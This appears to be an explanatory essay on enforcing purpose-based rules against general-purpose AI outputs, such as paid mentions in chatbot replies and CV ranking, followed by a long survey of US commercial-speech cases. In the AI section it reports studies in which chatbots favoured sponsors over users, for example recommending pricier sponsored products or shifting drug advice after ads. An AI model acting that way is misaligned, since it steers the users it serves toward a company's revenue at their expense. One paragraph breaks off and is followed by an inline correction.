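# Can rules that depend on the purpose of AI outputs be enforced when purposes are mixed or unclear?

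## What it means for a rule to depend on an output's purpose

A rule is purpose-keyed if its duties depend on what a message, an output or an AI system is for, and not only on the wording or the technology. Many laws and many companies' own rules are purpose-keyed. Most of them sort things into tiers, which are categories that each carry their own level of duties or protection. For example, a blogger paid by a mattress maker may have to disclose the payment, while a neighbour who praises the same mattress doesn't have to disclose anything. A state may allow only licensed professionals to treat depression but let anyone cheer up a depressed friend. Software that screens job applicants may need testing and record-keeping that the same software would not need for sorting recipes.

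Rules like these long predate AI, and they work reasonably well where the purpose is easy to see. A copywriter knows when they are writing an advertisement, and a firm that builds a CV-screening tool sells it for that use. A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot assistant, has many uses, so the product alone doesn't show what a given output is for. The same chatbot drafts advertisements, comforts people in distress and sorts job applications, sometimes for one person in one sitting. Whether anyone can still enforce a purpose-based rule on such a system depends partly on what "purpose" means in that rule, and the word has had rather different meanings in different rules.

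### Why lawmakers use purpose at all

The same words carry different risks in different uses. "Magnesium helps a lot of people sleep" is small talk between colleagues, advice when it comes from a pharmacist, and a sales pitch on the manufacturer's website. How much harm it can do depends on how much the listener relies on it and what the speaker stands to gain, neither of which can be judged from the words alone. US law makes a similar distinction by letting governments regulate commercial speech (speech that proposes a sale or mainly serves the speaker's economic interest) more freely than other speech.

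Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that regulators should generally target AI's uses and consequences, and keep technical thresholds as a last resort. One general-purpose model can help choose whom to hire, which risks discrimination. It can also write children's stories, which might contain unsuitable material, or draft legal documents, which might invent facts or leak client information. These uses have little in common beyond the model's size and the computing power used to train it. A rule based on those properties will miss a small model that spreads misinformation and catch a large one that simulates the climate. Such a rule also invites evasion. The paper gives the example of EU legislation that targeted crops altered with one particular DNA technique. Seed producers switched to modifying crops with chemicals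 and radiation, which the legislation did not cover.

The drawback of rules based on purpose is that purpose is hard to verify. An inspector can check how much computing power a developer used, as Wang and colleagues grant, and two inspectors will get the same number. Nobody can measure a purpose that way. Lawmakers can use more than one basis for rules, as the EU did in its AI Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

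### A sleepless user and a stack of CVs

Two invented cases illustrate the difficulty. In the first, an anxious user who can't sleep writes to a chatbot at two in the morning. The chatbot replies with a few comforting sentences, a breathing exercise and a suggestion to try a particular supplement, whose maker has paid for the mention.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why the company keeps advertising out of its Claude models, describes a nearly identical case. A user mentions trouble sleeping, and an ad-funded assistant has to weigh the likely causes against the chance of a sale. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the conflict it describes is real. So far, the large companies describe more cautious practices than placing a paid mention inside a comforting reply. According to OpenAI's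 *Ads in ChatGPT*, labelled ads appear below the chatbot's reply, run on separate systems and do not influence the answer. Google has moved closer to the invented case. Its *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of ads within the list of recommendations in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, with a "Sponsored" label and an explanation written by its Gemini model.

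In the other case, a recruiter pastes two hundred CVs into a general assistant and asks for the best ten, in order. The assistant's developer sells it as a help with writing, research and office work, and nobody has set it up for hiring. This is an unremarkable thing to do. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI in recruitment, counts *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026)|

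[Correction: the last sentence above broke off with a faulty marker. Delete it; the paragraph continues as follows.]

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, lists comparing and re-ranking candidates among the regular uses of language models since 2023. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a study that compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 real applicants with those of human recruiters, without training the model for the task.

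### Whose purpose, which unit, what evidence

Anyone who writes a purpose-keyed rule has to choose whose purpose counts, what unit to classify and what to accept as evidence.

The purpose could be that of the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, or the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. It could also be the user's or the audience's. In the CV case, the provider meant to sell a general assistant and the recruiter's firm means to screen people, so the purpose depends on which party is considered. In the supplement case, the user wants to sleep, the maker wants to sell the supplement, and the chatbot company wants a contented user and a fee. The EU AI Act starts from the use that the provider intends.

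A rule can avoid some of this difficulty by considering how an output affects its audience, so that nobody has to prove what the company intended. For example, a 2015 US Federal Trade Commission policy, quoted in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), treats unrecognisable advertising as deceptive if it misleads consumers into believing that it is independent. But people who do not notice an advertisement will not complain about it, and users often miss personalised ads inside chatbot replies, according to research summarised in *LLMAdBench* (2026).

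A rule can assign a purpose to the whole system, a conversation, a reply or a sentence. In the sleepless user's case, the system is a general assistant, the conversation is probably about health, and one sentence is an advertisement while the rest are not. Smaller units make purposes easier to separate, but they may hide how the parts affect each other, because the comfort may be what makes the advertisement persuasive. The parts can also be closely combined, as in the shopping ads that PPC Land's *Google tests two shopping ad placements inside AI Mode results* describes. The advertiser supplies the product data, the model writes the sentences, and the reader sees one block with little but a label to mark it off.

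Labelling an ad also doesn't stop it from influencing the unlabelled part of a response. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) tested 12 models on 33 physician-written clinical cases. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. A rule that covered only the labelled words would have missed the change in the advice. OpenAI's separation of systems matters here because, by default, ChatGPT has no access to the ads on the user's screen.

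A regulator can look for evidence of purpose in claims, content, money or behaviour. Claims are easy to check but also easy to write, which is why the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a disclaimer little weight where the provider's marketing promotes the use it disclaims. Content may be identical in a paid and an unpaid mention. Poor quality will not reveal the paid one either, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting models to serve ads lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. Evidence of payment would do much to show why the supplement was mentioned, but the record is in the company's accounts, not in the chat. The ranking of CVs has no such payment to identify its purpose.

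Behaviour means what a system does over many trials. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks in which the company's revenue conflicted with the user's interest. Most of the models favoured the company in many of these situations, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product at almost twice the price in 83% of cases. Such a test can reveal a commercial bias without access to the company's accounts, but it cannot show whether a particular mention was an advertisement.

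OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) combine these choices in a working rule that keeps ads out of conversations about a user's sensitive health condition or a specific person's significant mental distress. The unit is the conversation, and the evidence is its content and context, including whether the subject is central. Ads may still be allowed if the subject comes up only in passing, and they may still be excluded if the framing is educational or fictional. The policies largely avoid the question of whose purpose counts. The sleepless user is still a borderline case, since ads might be allowed after a remark about a bad night but should not be after an account of severe anxiety.

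### Mixed, ambiguous and shifting purposes

A message or system has a mixed purpose when it serves two or more purposes at once. The reply to the sleepless user is mixed even for someone who knows every fact about it, including those about payment. Real conversations often have mixed purposes. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) sorted conversations into types such as counselling, coaching and companionship. The study's *Appendix* (2025) reports that human raters found it hard to agree on exact labels because users combined several kinds of conversation. One thread about trouble at work could include advice on handling a colleague, career coaching and talk of burnout that might need clinical attention. The researchers therefore allowed a conversation to have several labels. Lawmakers can do that too, but they then have to decide which duties prevail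 when the duties attached to different labels conflict.

An output's purpose is ambiguous when there is too little evidence to tell what it is. Without the payment record, the supplement might be an advertisement or ordinary advice. A request to "compare these CVs" might come from a recruiter or from a careers teacher preparing a class. More facts can resolve ambiguity, but they can't reduce a mixture of purposes to one, and they may reveal that an output has several.

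A purpose can also change during use. Anthropic's researchers noticed that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the user had not come for that. A recruiter might begin by asking for help with the wording of a job advertisement and end by asking for a ranking, so a label based on the first message would be wrong by the last. *Mind The Gap* (2026) similarly objects to the AI Act's "static" intended purpose because AI agents, which carry out tasks in repeated steps with software tools, find methods that nobody programmed. This is better evidence that methods change than that purposes do. An agent told to fill a vacancy may start ranking people on its own, which moves its activity into a stricter tier even though its goal hasn't changed.

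### The vocabulary of classifiers and audits

Classifiers and audits are the two main ways enforcers can check AI outputs against purpose categories. A classifier is a program that assigns an output, a prompt or a conversation to a category, often with a probability. It can be a language model that answers a question. Anthropic's researchers, for example, had a model read each conversation and answer yes or no to whether its purpose was "primarily" to generate content. With "primarily" in the question, even a conversation with mixed purposes gets a single answer. In an audit, a regulator or an outside party examines whether a system or a company follows a rule. Auditors may read documents, sample records or put test questions to the system, and they may also examine a classifier.

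Suppose the regulated category is paid mentions. A false positive is an item that the classifier wrongly flags as a paid mention, such as honest advice about magnesium. A false negative is a paid mention that the classifier misses, such as one that passes for advice. Precision is the share of flagged items that are paid mentions, and recall is the share of paid mentions that the classifier flags.

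Recall and precision both depend on the classifier, but precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that belong in the category. For example, if 300 of 10,000 replies contain a paid mention, the base rate is 3%. If a classifier catches 270 of the 300, its recall is 90%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,700, it produces 485 false positives, so only 270 of its 755 flags are right, a precision of about 36%. Low base rates are common for purposes that interest lawmakers. Anthropic's researchers put emotional and personal conversations at 2.9% of Claude use. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* describes a separate analysis of a million conversations, in which about 6% sought personal advice. The two figures count different things, and the base rate depends on which definition is chosen.

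These measures also need a right answer to compare with. Wang and colleagues note that metrics such as accuracy and recall typically need a known "ground truth", which developers of task-specific systems can often take from past outcomes. The tester may not know the right label for an ambiguous message, and a mixed message may have no single right label until whoever wrote the rule says how to choose one.

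## How the US Supreme Court classifies messages that both sell and inform

US courts give commercial speech less First Amendment protection than other speech. When a leaflet both sells and informs, a judge therefore has to decide which kind of speech it is before deciding how strictly to review the law restricting it. The commercial speech cases are a well-documented example of applying a rule that depends on purpose to mixed messages, with opinions going back to 1942 that explain how judges classified the speech.

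If the speech is fully protected, a law that restricts it because of its content usually has to survive strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling reason for the law and show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve it, and most laws fail. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp* (1983), Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the Court had upheld such restrictions on noncommercial speech "only in the most extraordinary circumstances". Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny instead. The Court set out the usual test in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission of New York* (1980), and a judge who applies it takes four steps:

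1. Check that the speech concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading. If it fails on either count, the government may ban it.
2. Ask whether the government has a substantial interest in restricting the speech.
3. Ask whether the restriction directly advances that interest.
4. Ask whether the restriction is more extensive than the interest requires.

The government still has to justify the restriction under this test, and it can lose. In *Central Hudson*, New York's utility regulator had banned electric companies from running advertisements that promoted electricity use. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban advanced it. The ban failed at the fourth step because it also covered advertisements for equipment that would save energy.

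On the same day, the Court decided a second case against the same regulator, which had forbidden utilities to enclose leaflets on controversial public issues with their bills. Consolidated Edison had sent out a leaflet with its bills arguing for nuclear power. The Court treated the leaflet as fully protected speech, although a company that sells electricity has an obvious interest in how the public feels about power stations. The two cases show that a message's protection depends heavily on how the Court classifies it, and that an economic interest doesn't settle the classification.

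The first step matters most for mixed messages. The government can generally ban a claim in an advertisement just for being misleading, but it can rarely ban a claim in a political argument for that reason. A seller who gets a sales pitch classified as public debate is therefore much freer to make misleading claims.

### A submarine and a two-sided handbill

The earliest of the leading cases involved F. J. Chrestensen, who owned a former US Navy submarine and charged the public to tour it. In 1940 New York City refused to let him dock at a city pier, so he used a state-owned one and prepared a handbill with a picture of the submarine and the ticket prices, 25 cents for adults and 15 for children. The police told him that the city's Sanitary Code banned handing out commercial advertising in the streets, but that he could distribute handbills containing only information or a public protest.

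Chrestensen redesigned his handbill. He took the prices off the front, toned down the invitation, and added a long complaint on the back about the dock commissioner who had turned him away. The police said he could distribute the complaint by itself. He had the two-sided version printed anyway, and they stopped him from distributing it.

Chrestensen sued, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for him by two votes to one in *Chrestensen v. Valentine* (1941). The city had argued that its ordinance applied only to handbills that were "primarily" commercial. Judge Charles Clark, writing for the majority, asked how a court could measure that. It could count words, which would make the handbill mostly protest, or compare the layout of the two sides, which came out about even. It could also look for Chrestensen's motive, but Clark did not see how anyone could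 say that this was only financial. He reasoned that a man who broods on an injustice may come to see himself as a crusader, and that the American colonists had acted for freedom when they resisted a tax on tea. Clark also objected that police officers would have to decide in the street why a citizen was speaking.

Judge Jerome Frank's dissent is the more useful opinion for understanding enforcement. Frank thought there were two handbills, connected only because Chrestensen had paid a printer to put them on one sheet. A seller could just as easily print an attack on Nazism on a car advertisement. Frank also thought the worry about motive was overdone, because courts infer purposes from evidence all the time and the evidence here was plentiful. Chrestensen's first draft had been openly commercial, and he had signed an agreed statement of facts that called the front of the sheet advertising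 and put the profits at stake at more than $3,000. Frank accepted that some handbills might combine two purposes too closely to separate. For those, he would have had the court look for the dominant purpose, and he pointed out that judges draw lines through matters of degree in most areas of law.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in *Valentine v. Chrestensen* (1942). Chrestensen's lawyers had argued that the advertisement was "inextricably" attached to material of public interest. Justice Owen Roberts declined to weigh one part against the other, because the agreed facts showed that Chrestensen had added the protest to evade the ordinance. If that worked, Roberts wrote, any merchant who wanted to hand out advertising "need only append a civic appeal, or a moral platitude".

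The decision also held that the Constitution did not protect "purely commercial advertising" at all. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Valentine v. Chrestensen* rightly criticizes the Court for giving neither a reason nor a precedent for this, and the Court abandoned that part of the ruling in the 1970s. It kept the argument about evasion, which it had repeated a year after *Valentine* in *Jamison v. Texas* (1943), a case about leaflets for a free public meeting.

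The ruling is of limited use for classifying other messages, though, because it relied on evidence of Chrestensen's intent. Roberts could find an intent to evade because Chrestensen had shown the police his successive drafts and then agreed to a written account of what he had done. If another exhibitor had planned from the start to complain and advertise on the same sheet, the handbill could have been identical, and the opinion gives no way to classify it.

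### Health pamphlets from a condom maker

By 1983 commercial speech had an intermediate level of protection. In *Bolger*, decided that year, the Court had to classify mailings whose commercial and informational content was much harder to separate. The case concerned a federal law, descended from the Comstock Act of 1873, that banned mailing unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives. The Postal Service did not apply the law to senders with no commercial interest, so a charity could mail a pamphlet that a manufacturer could not.

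Youngs Drug Products, which sold Trojan condoms, wanted to mail several kinds of material to the public. Most of it was flyers listing prices and quantities, which the Court had no difficulty classifying. The company also wanted to mail two informational pamphlets. The twelve-page *Condoms and Human Sexuality* described a number of Trojan varieties in detail, with the advantages of each. The eight-page *Plain Talk about Venereal Disease* covered symptoms, risks, treatment and prevention. It discussed condoms repeatedly but mentioned the brand only at the bottom of the last page, in a note saying that Youngs, the distributor of Trojan-brand prophylactics, had contributed the pamphlet as a public service.

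Marshall's opinion classified both pamphlets as commercial speech based on three factors: Youngs conceded that the pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. Marshall said that the three together gave "strong support" for the commercial label, but that none would be enough alone. An advertisement can be political speech, as in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), where the Court protected a paid newspaper notice seeking support for the civil rights movement. Product names also appear in plenty of speech that isn't selling anything. And if an economic motive were enough, most newspapers and publishers would be producing commercial speech.

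A footnote adds that a court need not find all three factors in every case. Judges know which facts to look for, but they have no rule for classifying a message with only two of the factors and no guidance on which factor matters most.

*Plain Talk* fit the second factor poorly because it said so little about Trojans. Marshall answered that a company with a large enough share of the market can promote its product without naming its brand, since it will make most of the extra sales anyway. Youngs had described itself to the Court as the leader in making and selling contraceptives. Marshall also cited an egg industry association whose misleading advertisements about eggs and cholesterol sold eggs without naming a brand. This reasoning makes economic sense, but it relies on the company's market share, rather than the pamphlet's content, as evidence of purpose. A small competitor that mailed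 the same eight pages would have had a better claim to be informing the public.

Youngs argued that its pamphlets deserved full protection because they discussed important public issues. Marshall replied that a company already has full protection when it comments directly on a public issue, so it doesn't need the same protection for comments it makes while selling a product. Otherwise advertisers could shield false product claims from regulation just by mentioning a public issue.

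Youngs still won. The government said the ban was meant to spare people offensive mail and help parents control how their children learned about birth control. Marshall gave little weight to preventing offense, since anyone offended could throw the pamphlet away. He considered helping parents a substantial interest, but the ban did little to serve it and kept truthful information from adults, including parents. The ban therefore failed even the easier test for commercial speech, so classifying *Plain Talk* as commercial did not change the outcome. The classification may have mattered more in the lower court, which had treated the pamphlets as commercial and allowed Youngs to mail them only in envelopes that hid the contents and carried a warning that they were promotional. Youngs did not appeal those conditions, so the Supreme Court did not rule on them.

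### Charity appeals and a Tupperware party

Five years later, in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988), the Court considered a mixture that the state itself had created. The case concerned professional fundraisers, whom charities hire to ask the public for money. North Carolina required them to hold a licence and limited their fees. A fee of up to 20% of the money raised counted as reasonable. A fee between 20% and 35% counted as unreasonable if the appeal had not involved spreading information or advocating on public issues as the charity directed, so this part of the law also depended on the appeal's purpose. Fundraisers also had to tell potential donors what percentage of their collections over the previous twelve months had reached the charities.

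The Court struck down all of these provisions, including the disclosure rule. North Carolina had defended that rule by arguing that the percentage was commercial speech, because it described the terms of a financial transaction, and that the state could therefore require its disclosure fairly freely. The Court answered that even if the statement would be commercial on its own, it was "inextricably intertwined" with the charitable appeal around it, and the Court had long treated such appeals as fully protected. It refused to apply separate tests to separate phrases and gave the whole appeal full protection. The judges also considered how the rule would affect the appeal, and expected many donors who heard an unfavourable percentage to close the door or hang up before the fundraiser could explain it.

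If a message that mixes commercial and protected speech gets full protection as a whole, companies have a reason to mix the two. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Trustees of State University of New York v. Fox* (1989), decided one year after *Riley*, dealt with that possibility. The state university did not allow private businesses to operate on its premises. In October 1982, a representative of American Future Systems was demonstrating housewares in a student's dormitory room at the Cortland campus, at what the Court called a "Tupperware party". Campus police asked her to leave and arrested her when she refused. Students who wanted to host such parties sued. The presentations also taught people how to manage money and run an efficient home, and the students argued that the teaching and the selling were inextricably intertwined.

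Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six of the nine justices, rejected this argument. In *Riley*, he reasoned, state law had required the fundraisers to combine the two kinds of speech, but no "law of man or of nature" prevented the company from selling housewares and teaching home economics separately. Adding the lessons, he wrote, no more turned the sales pitch into education than opening it with a prayer would have turned it into religious speech.

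The two decisions are therefore consistent if the test is whether anything other than the speaker's choice forces the commercial and protected speech together. A state gains no extra power over protected speech by requiring a commercial statement in it, and a seller gains no extra freedom for a sales pitch by adding protected speech. Frank made a similar point about the submarine handbill in 1941, when he noted that only Chrestensen's choice had joined its two sides.

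Another holding in *Fox* considerably narrows the category of commercial speech. University officials testified that their rule would also keep paid tutors, job counsellors, lawyers and doctors from seeing students in their rooms. The U.S. Supreme Court said that such advice is speech for profit but not commercial speech, because it does not propose a commercial transaction. Three dissenting justices would have struck down the rule immediately because it reached so much of this protected speech. The majority instead sent the case back to the lower courts. It also relaxed the fourth step of *Central Hudson*, holding that a restriction on commercial speech needs a reasonable "fit" with the government's aim but does not have to be the least restrictive option available.

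### How far "law or nature" decides new cases

Half of Scalia's distinction is easy to apply, because anyone can read a statute and see whether it compels a speaker to include a particular statement. But compulsion can't be the whole test. Drug companies have to include information about risks in their advertisements, and nobody supposes that this turns the advertisements into fully protected medical education. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are fairly lenient in reviewing laws that require factual disclosures in advertising. It seems to matter which kind of speech came first. In *Riley*, the state forced an arguably commercial sentence into a charity's appeal that was already protected. The case also involved a single compelled sentence, which the Court never firmly held to be commercial, so it gives little guidance on a message that is half sales pitch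 and half information.

The "nature" half is harder to apply, because Scalia gave no example of commercial and protected speech that are inseparable by nature. If the word is read literally, hardly anything qualifies. A newspaper could be printed without advertisements, and a charity could ask for money without discussing its cause, yet newspapers and charitable appeals both have full protection. If economic necessity counts, the category becomes very large, because advertising pays for much journalism and entertainment.

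Seattle's Yellow Pages raised this problem when the city wanted to curb deliveries of the directories to reduce waste and the publishers objected. The directories contained telephone listings, community information and many paid advertisements, though no law required anyone to combine them. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the western states gave the directories full First Amendment protection, largely because it saw no principled way to distinguish them from newspapers. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Federal Court Rulings Reflect a Commercial Speech Doctrine in Need of Recalibration* (2012) used the case to argue that having to classify such publications leads to convoluted litigation and can discourage valuable speech. The foundation campaigns for business interests, but the line between commercial and fully protected speech does not seem to have been obvious in this case.

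The distinction is weakest when the same sentence both sells and informs. From 1995, critics accused Nike of running unsafe factories in Southeast Asia and underpaying the workers. According to a Cato Institute account, the company hired Andrew Young, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, to investigate. When Young largely cleared Nike, it publicised the results in press releases, "editorial advertisements" and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, alleging that Nike had made false statements to consumers. California's highest court held in 2002 that the statements were commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding whether the statements were commercial speech.

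*Bolger* supports either side. Nike was commenting directly on a public controversy, for which Marshall promised companies full protection, but it was also describing how it made the shoes it was selling. *Fox* doesn't help much, because Nike's two messages can't be separated. Chrestensen could have printed the two sides of his sheet separately, and the Tupperware company could have left out the advice on budgeting. But the same sentence about wages in a shoe factory both contributes to the debate and gives people a reason to buy the shoes.

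Lower courts still reach different results on informational material from businesses. Tushnet, a law professor who publishes notes on advertising cases, reported two decisions from early 2023. In the first, by Tushnet's summary, the court treated a healthcare company's messages about COVID-19 as advertisements where they praised its services. Less than three weeks later, a court held that a video on a company's YouTube channel was informational and not commercial. The rulings don't contradict each other, because the facts and legal claims differed, but they suggest that a company can't predict how its material will be classified from its usefulness.

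The Supreme Court had little to find out about purpose in these cases. Chrestensen agreed in writing that one side of his sheet was advertising, Youngs conceded that its pamphlets were advertisements, and the Tupperware parties in *Fox* undoubtedly proposed a sale. The purposes were mixed but clear, so the justices only had to decide what followed from them. When a company denies that it was selling anything, judges have to look into its motive, and the lower courts have developed their own ways of doing that.

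### The quarrel over either-or classification

Critics object that this case law makes courts classify each message as commercial or noncommercial, when many messages don't fit either category. Some argue that this gives speech too little protection. Once a court calls a pamphlet commercial, every sentence in it receives the lower level of protection, including sentences that would have been fully protected in a pamphlet from somebody else. Some legal scholars add that the Court has repeatedly called commercial speech "subordinate" without properly explaining why, which makes the loss of protection harder to justify.

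Justice John Paul Stevens made the point about *Plain Talk* in a separate opinion in *Bolger*. The pamphlet's note about Trojan condoms implicitly praised a product, and Stevens was comfortable treating a law against misleading product claims as a regulation of commercial speech. But most of the pamphlet gave health information, such as the early signs of syphilis. That information posed no commercial danger, and Stevens saw no reason why the publisher's profit motive should give the state more power over it.

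The same choice can also protect too much, because a court that finds the parts inseparable and fully protects the whole message also fully protects the commercial part. After *Riley*, a fundraiser who keeps most of the money does not have to say so when asking for a donation. The Court pointed out that North Carolina could still publish the figures itself and prosecute fraud, but donors are more likely to use a fact they hear with the request than one in a government file. If the Supreme Court had given Nike full protection, consumers would have found it much harder to sue over false statements about its factories. Felix Wu's *The Commercial Difference* offers a reason to keep a separate category for commercial speech. It argues that the interest in corporate and commercial speech is "derivative", meaning that people value such speech for reasons other than the rights of the company that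 goes to court. That interest can still be strong enough to justify careful review of advertising bans, but Wu's argument suggests that a company loses less than a person would when a court gives its speech less protection.

The Court has always defended its approach as a way to prevent evasion, since every advertiser would mention a public issue if that were enough to change the classification. This reasoning is convincing for Chrestensen, who admitted most of the facts against him, and for the Tupperware party, where the budgeting advice was incidental. It is less convincing for *Plain Talk*, in which health information filled nearly all of the eight pages and the brand name was a minor addition. Marshall worried about false or misleading product information, but the Postal Service had never claimed that anything in the pamphlets was false.

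Stevens suggested that courts could avoid much of the problem by looking at the nature of the regulation before classifying the speech. A court can apply the commercial test to a law that protects buyers from being misled, and a seller can't avoid that test by adding a paragraph about public health. But if a law restricts speech for a reason unrelated to commerce, such as offensiveness, the court should judge it as it would judge the same restriction on a charity. The ban in *Bolger* was of this second kind. New York's handbill ordinance arguably was too, since the city defended it as a way to prevent litter, and protest handbills make as much litter as advertisements.

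The Court came close to adopting this idea in *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993), with Stevens writing for the majority. To make its pavements safer and tidier, Cincinnati had ordered publishers to remove 62 newsracks of free magazines that were mostly advertising, but it left between 1,500 and 2,000 newspaper racks in place. The Court struck the order down because the commercial racks were no more dangerous or ugly than the others, so the distinction was unrelated to the city's aim. Courts can use this approach to strike down rules that single out commercial speech for reasons unrelated to its commercial nature. It helps less when the selling causes the harm. A court that enforces a law against misleading product claims still has to decide whether a sentence like Nike's is a product claim.

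## How lower courts judge motive and whether a message can be split

When a speaker denies selling anything, the wording of the message rarely settles the question, so judges look beyond it to who paid whom, what employees said while preparing the message, and who received it. Of the three *Bolger* factors, the speaker's economic motive is the hardest to apply, because almost everyone who publishes hopes to gain from it. Judges also have to decide whether to classify a mixed message as a whole or separate the sales pitch from the rest.

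### A supplement guide and its top-rated company

The *NutriSearch Comparative Guide to Nutritional Supplements* rates more than a thousand products and awards medals to some of the companies that make them. Its author, Lyle MacWilliam, presented it as independent and scientific. Up to the fifth edition, it included a note that neither he nor the publisher, NutriSearch, was associated with any manufacturer in the book. Ariix, a supplement company that had tried and failed to get a medal, sued MacWilliam and NutriSearch, alleging that its competitor Usana was secretly paying for the top rating.

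According to the complaint, MacWilliam had been a Usana sales representative and conceived the guide as a way to sell Usana's products. When another company exposed the connection, he told Usana executives that he would create "more of a third-party appearance" and asked them to support him with speaking work. Usana allegedly agreed in exchange for the number one rating, and its payments eventually made up more than 90% of his income. In 2008, after other companies had won medals too, Usana withdrew its support. NutriSearch then created an "Editor's Choice" award and gave it to Usana, which paid MacWilliam $90,000 for a speaking tour.

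Ariix relied on the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue over false claims in "commercial advertising or promotion". Product reviews normally have full First Amendment protection, so Ariix needed to show that the guide was really promotion. Federal district judge Larry Burns dismissed the complaint twice. According to Tushnet's *Supplement guide isn't advertising or promotion under the Lanham Act* (2019), in the second ruling Burns saw nothing suspicious in a company promoting a guide that praised it, or in its hiring the guide's author as a speaker afterwards. He also thought the tour had happened too long before the fifth and sixth editions to be a payment for them.

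The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him by two votes to one in *Ariix, LLC v. NutriSearch Corporation* (2021). Judge Kenneth Lee, writing for the majority, found the first two *Bolger* factors of little help. The guide didn't look like an advertisement, but paid posts by social media influencers don't either. The guide's references to products didn't settle the question because genuine reviews also name products.

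That left motive, and Lee held that an economic motive counts only if it was the speaker's primary reason for speaking. Merely wanting to sell copies is not enough, but the benefit can be indirect, such as a better brand image. In the submarine case, Judge Clark had asked how a court could ever measure this. Lee inferred it from the speaker's alleged conduct. Besides the payments, he relied on the disclaimer, in which a publisher with obvious ties to Usana firmly denied having any, and on claims that NutriSearch had adjusted its criteria to suit Usana's marketing. For example, the sixth edition allegedly emphasised "cell-signaling" because Usana had a new campaign about it.

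Lee called the decision narrow. A reviewer who is biased, or who fails to disclose a financial interest, is not necessarily producing commercial speech. The decision also shows how little a text may matter to its classification. Neither side had filed a copy of the guide, so the judges had to rely on the complaint's description of it.

Judge Daniel Collins, dissenting, read the same allegations as showing only that Usana liked good reviews and rewarded them. MacWilliam might have flattered the company in the hope of more speaking work, but that did not make him its agent. Collins feared that if protection depended on what a reviewer hoped to gain indirectly, nobody could be sure which reviews the First Amendment protected. He would have asked whether the reviewer was promoting goods that were in some sense the reviewer's own, either because the manufacturer controlled the content or because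 the reviewer got a share of each sale. He cited a non-profit that certified eggs as humane and received five cents for every 30 dozen sold.

Collins's version would be easier to enforce, because instructions and commissions tend to leave records, while a primary motive always has to be inferred. It would also be easier to evade, because a company could reliably reward good reviews without ever asking for one.

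The case went back to Burns, who let it proceed in 2023. By then the complaint described how Usana responded when another company was about to beat it in the ratings, which Collins had found missing. According to Tushnet's *Agency liability theory satisfies “commercial advertising or promotion” requirement* (2023), the complaint alleges that a Usana executive told MacWilliam "we pay [Defendants] to make us number one", and that MacWilliam then worked with Usana to adjust his scoring. If that is true, the guide's purpose is fairly clear, but Ariix still had to prove the allegations.

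### Free referrals for "abortion pill reversal"

In New York, the absence of payment was central to a recent decision about medical claims. A medication abortion normally uses two drugs. Mifepristone blocks progesterone, a hormone that maintains pregnancy, and misoprostol, taken a day or two later, makes the uterus expel its contents. "Abortion pill reversal" means giving extra progesterone to a woman who has taken the first drug and changed her mind. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, considers it misleading to claim that the treatment is safe and effective. In May 2024 she sued Heartbeat International, which runs a hotline and referral network for the treatment, and eleven of its member organisations.

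Three other Christian non-profits, the National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) and two pregnancy centres in its network, had published much the same claims. They took the statements down and asked a federal court to stop James from suing them too. The court granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. The Second Circuit upheld it without dissent in *NIFLA v. James* (2025). It concluded that the statements were probably noncommercial because the groups had religious and moral reasons for speaking, charged nothing for their services, received nothing for referrals and didn't provide the treatment themselves.

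James argued that somebody eventually pays for the progesterone, and that readers would take the statements as an offer to arrange treatment. Judge Joseph Bianco replied that much the same is true of any non-profit that refers people to services, such as a group that tells women where they can get a free abortion in another state or one that matches immigrants with English classes. This is a good reason not to treat every referral as a sale, but it left James with much less power over claims she considers dangerous. Because the statements were noncommercial, she couldn't restrict them just by showing that they were misleading, and the court did not consider whether they were.

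The decision depends heavily on what the court had been told by December 2025. James had conceded, for purposes of the injunction, that the groups had no economic motive, and neither side had produced evidence about their fundraising. She also did not argue that her actions would survive strict scrutiny. The facts could change too, since one centre had said its medical partners might eventually give progesterone on its premises.

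Federal judges in California have classified similar statements as commercial. As the Second Circuit noted, a district court there refused NIFLA an injunction in 2025. NIFLA and its co-plaintiffs did not dispute that their work on abortion pill reversal helped them raise grants, and the judge saw this as a "powerful economic motivation". NIFLA's statements about the same treatment were therefore commercial speech in one federal court and probably noncommercial in another. The Second Circuit attributed the difference to the evidence about fundraising. A second Californian ruling, in June 2025, is easier to reconcile with the New York one because the organisation in that case provided the treatment itself.

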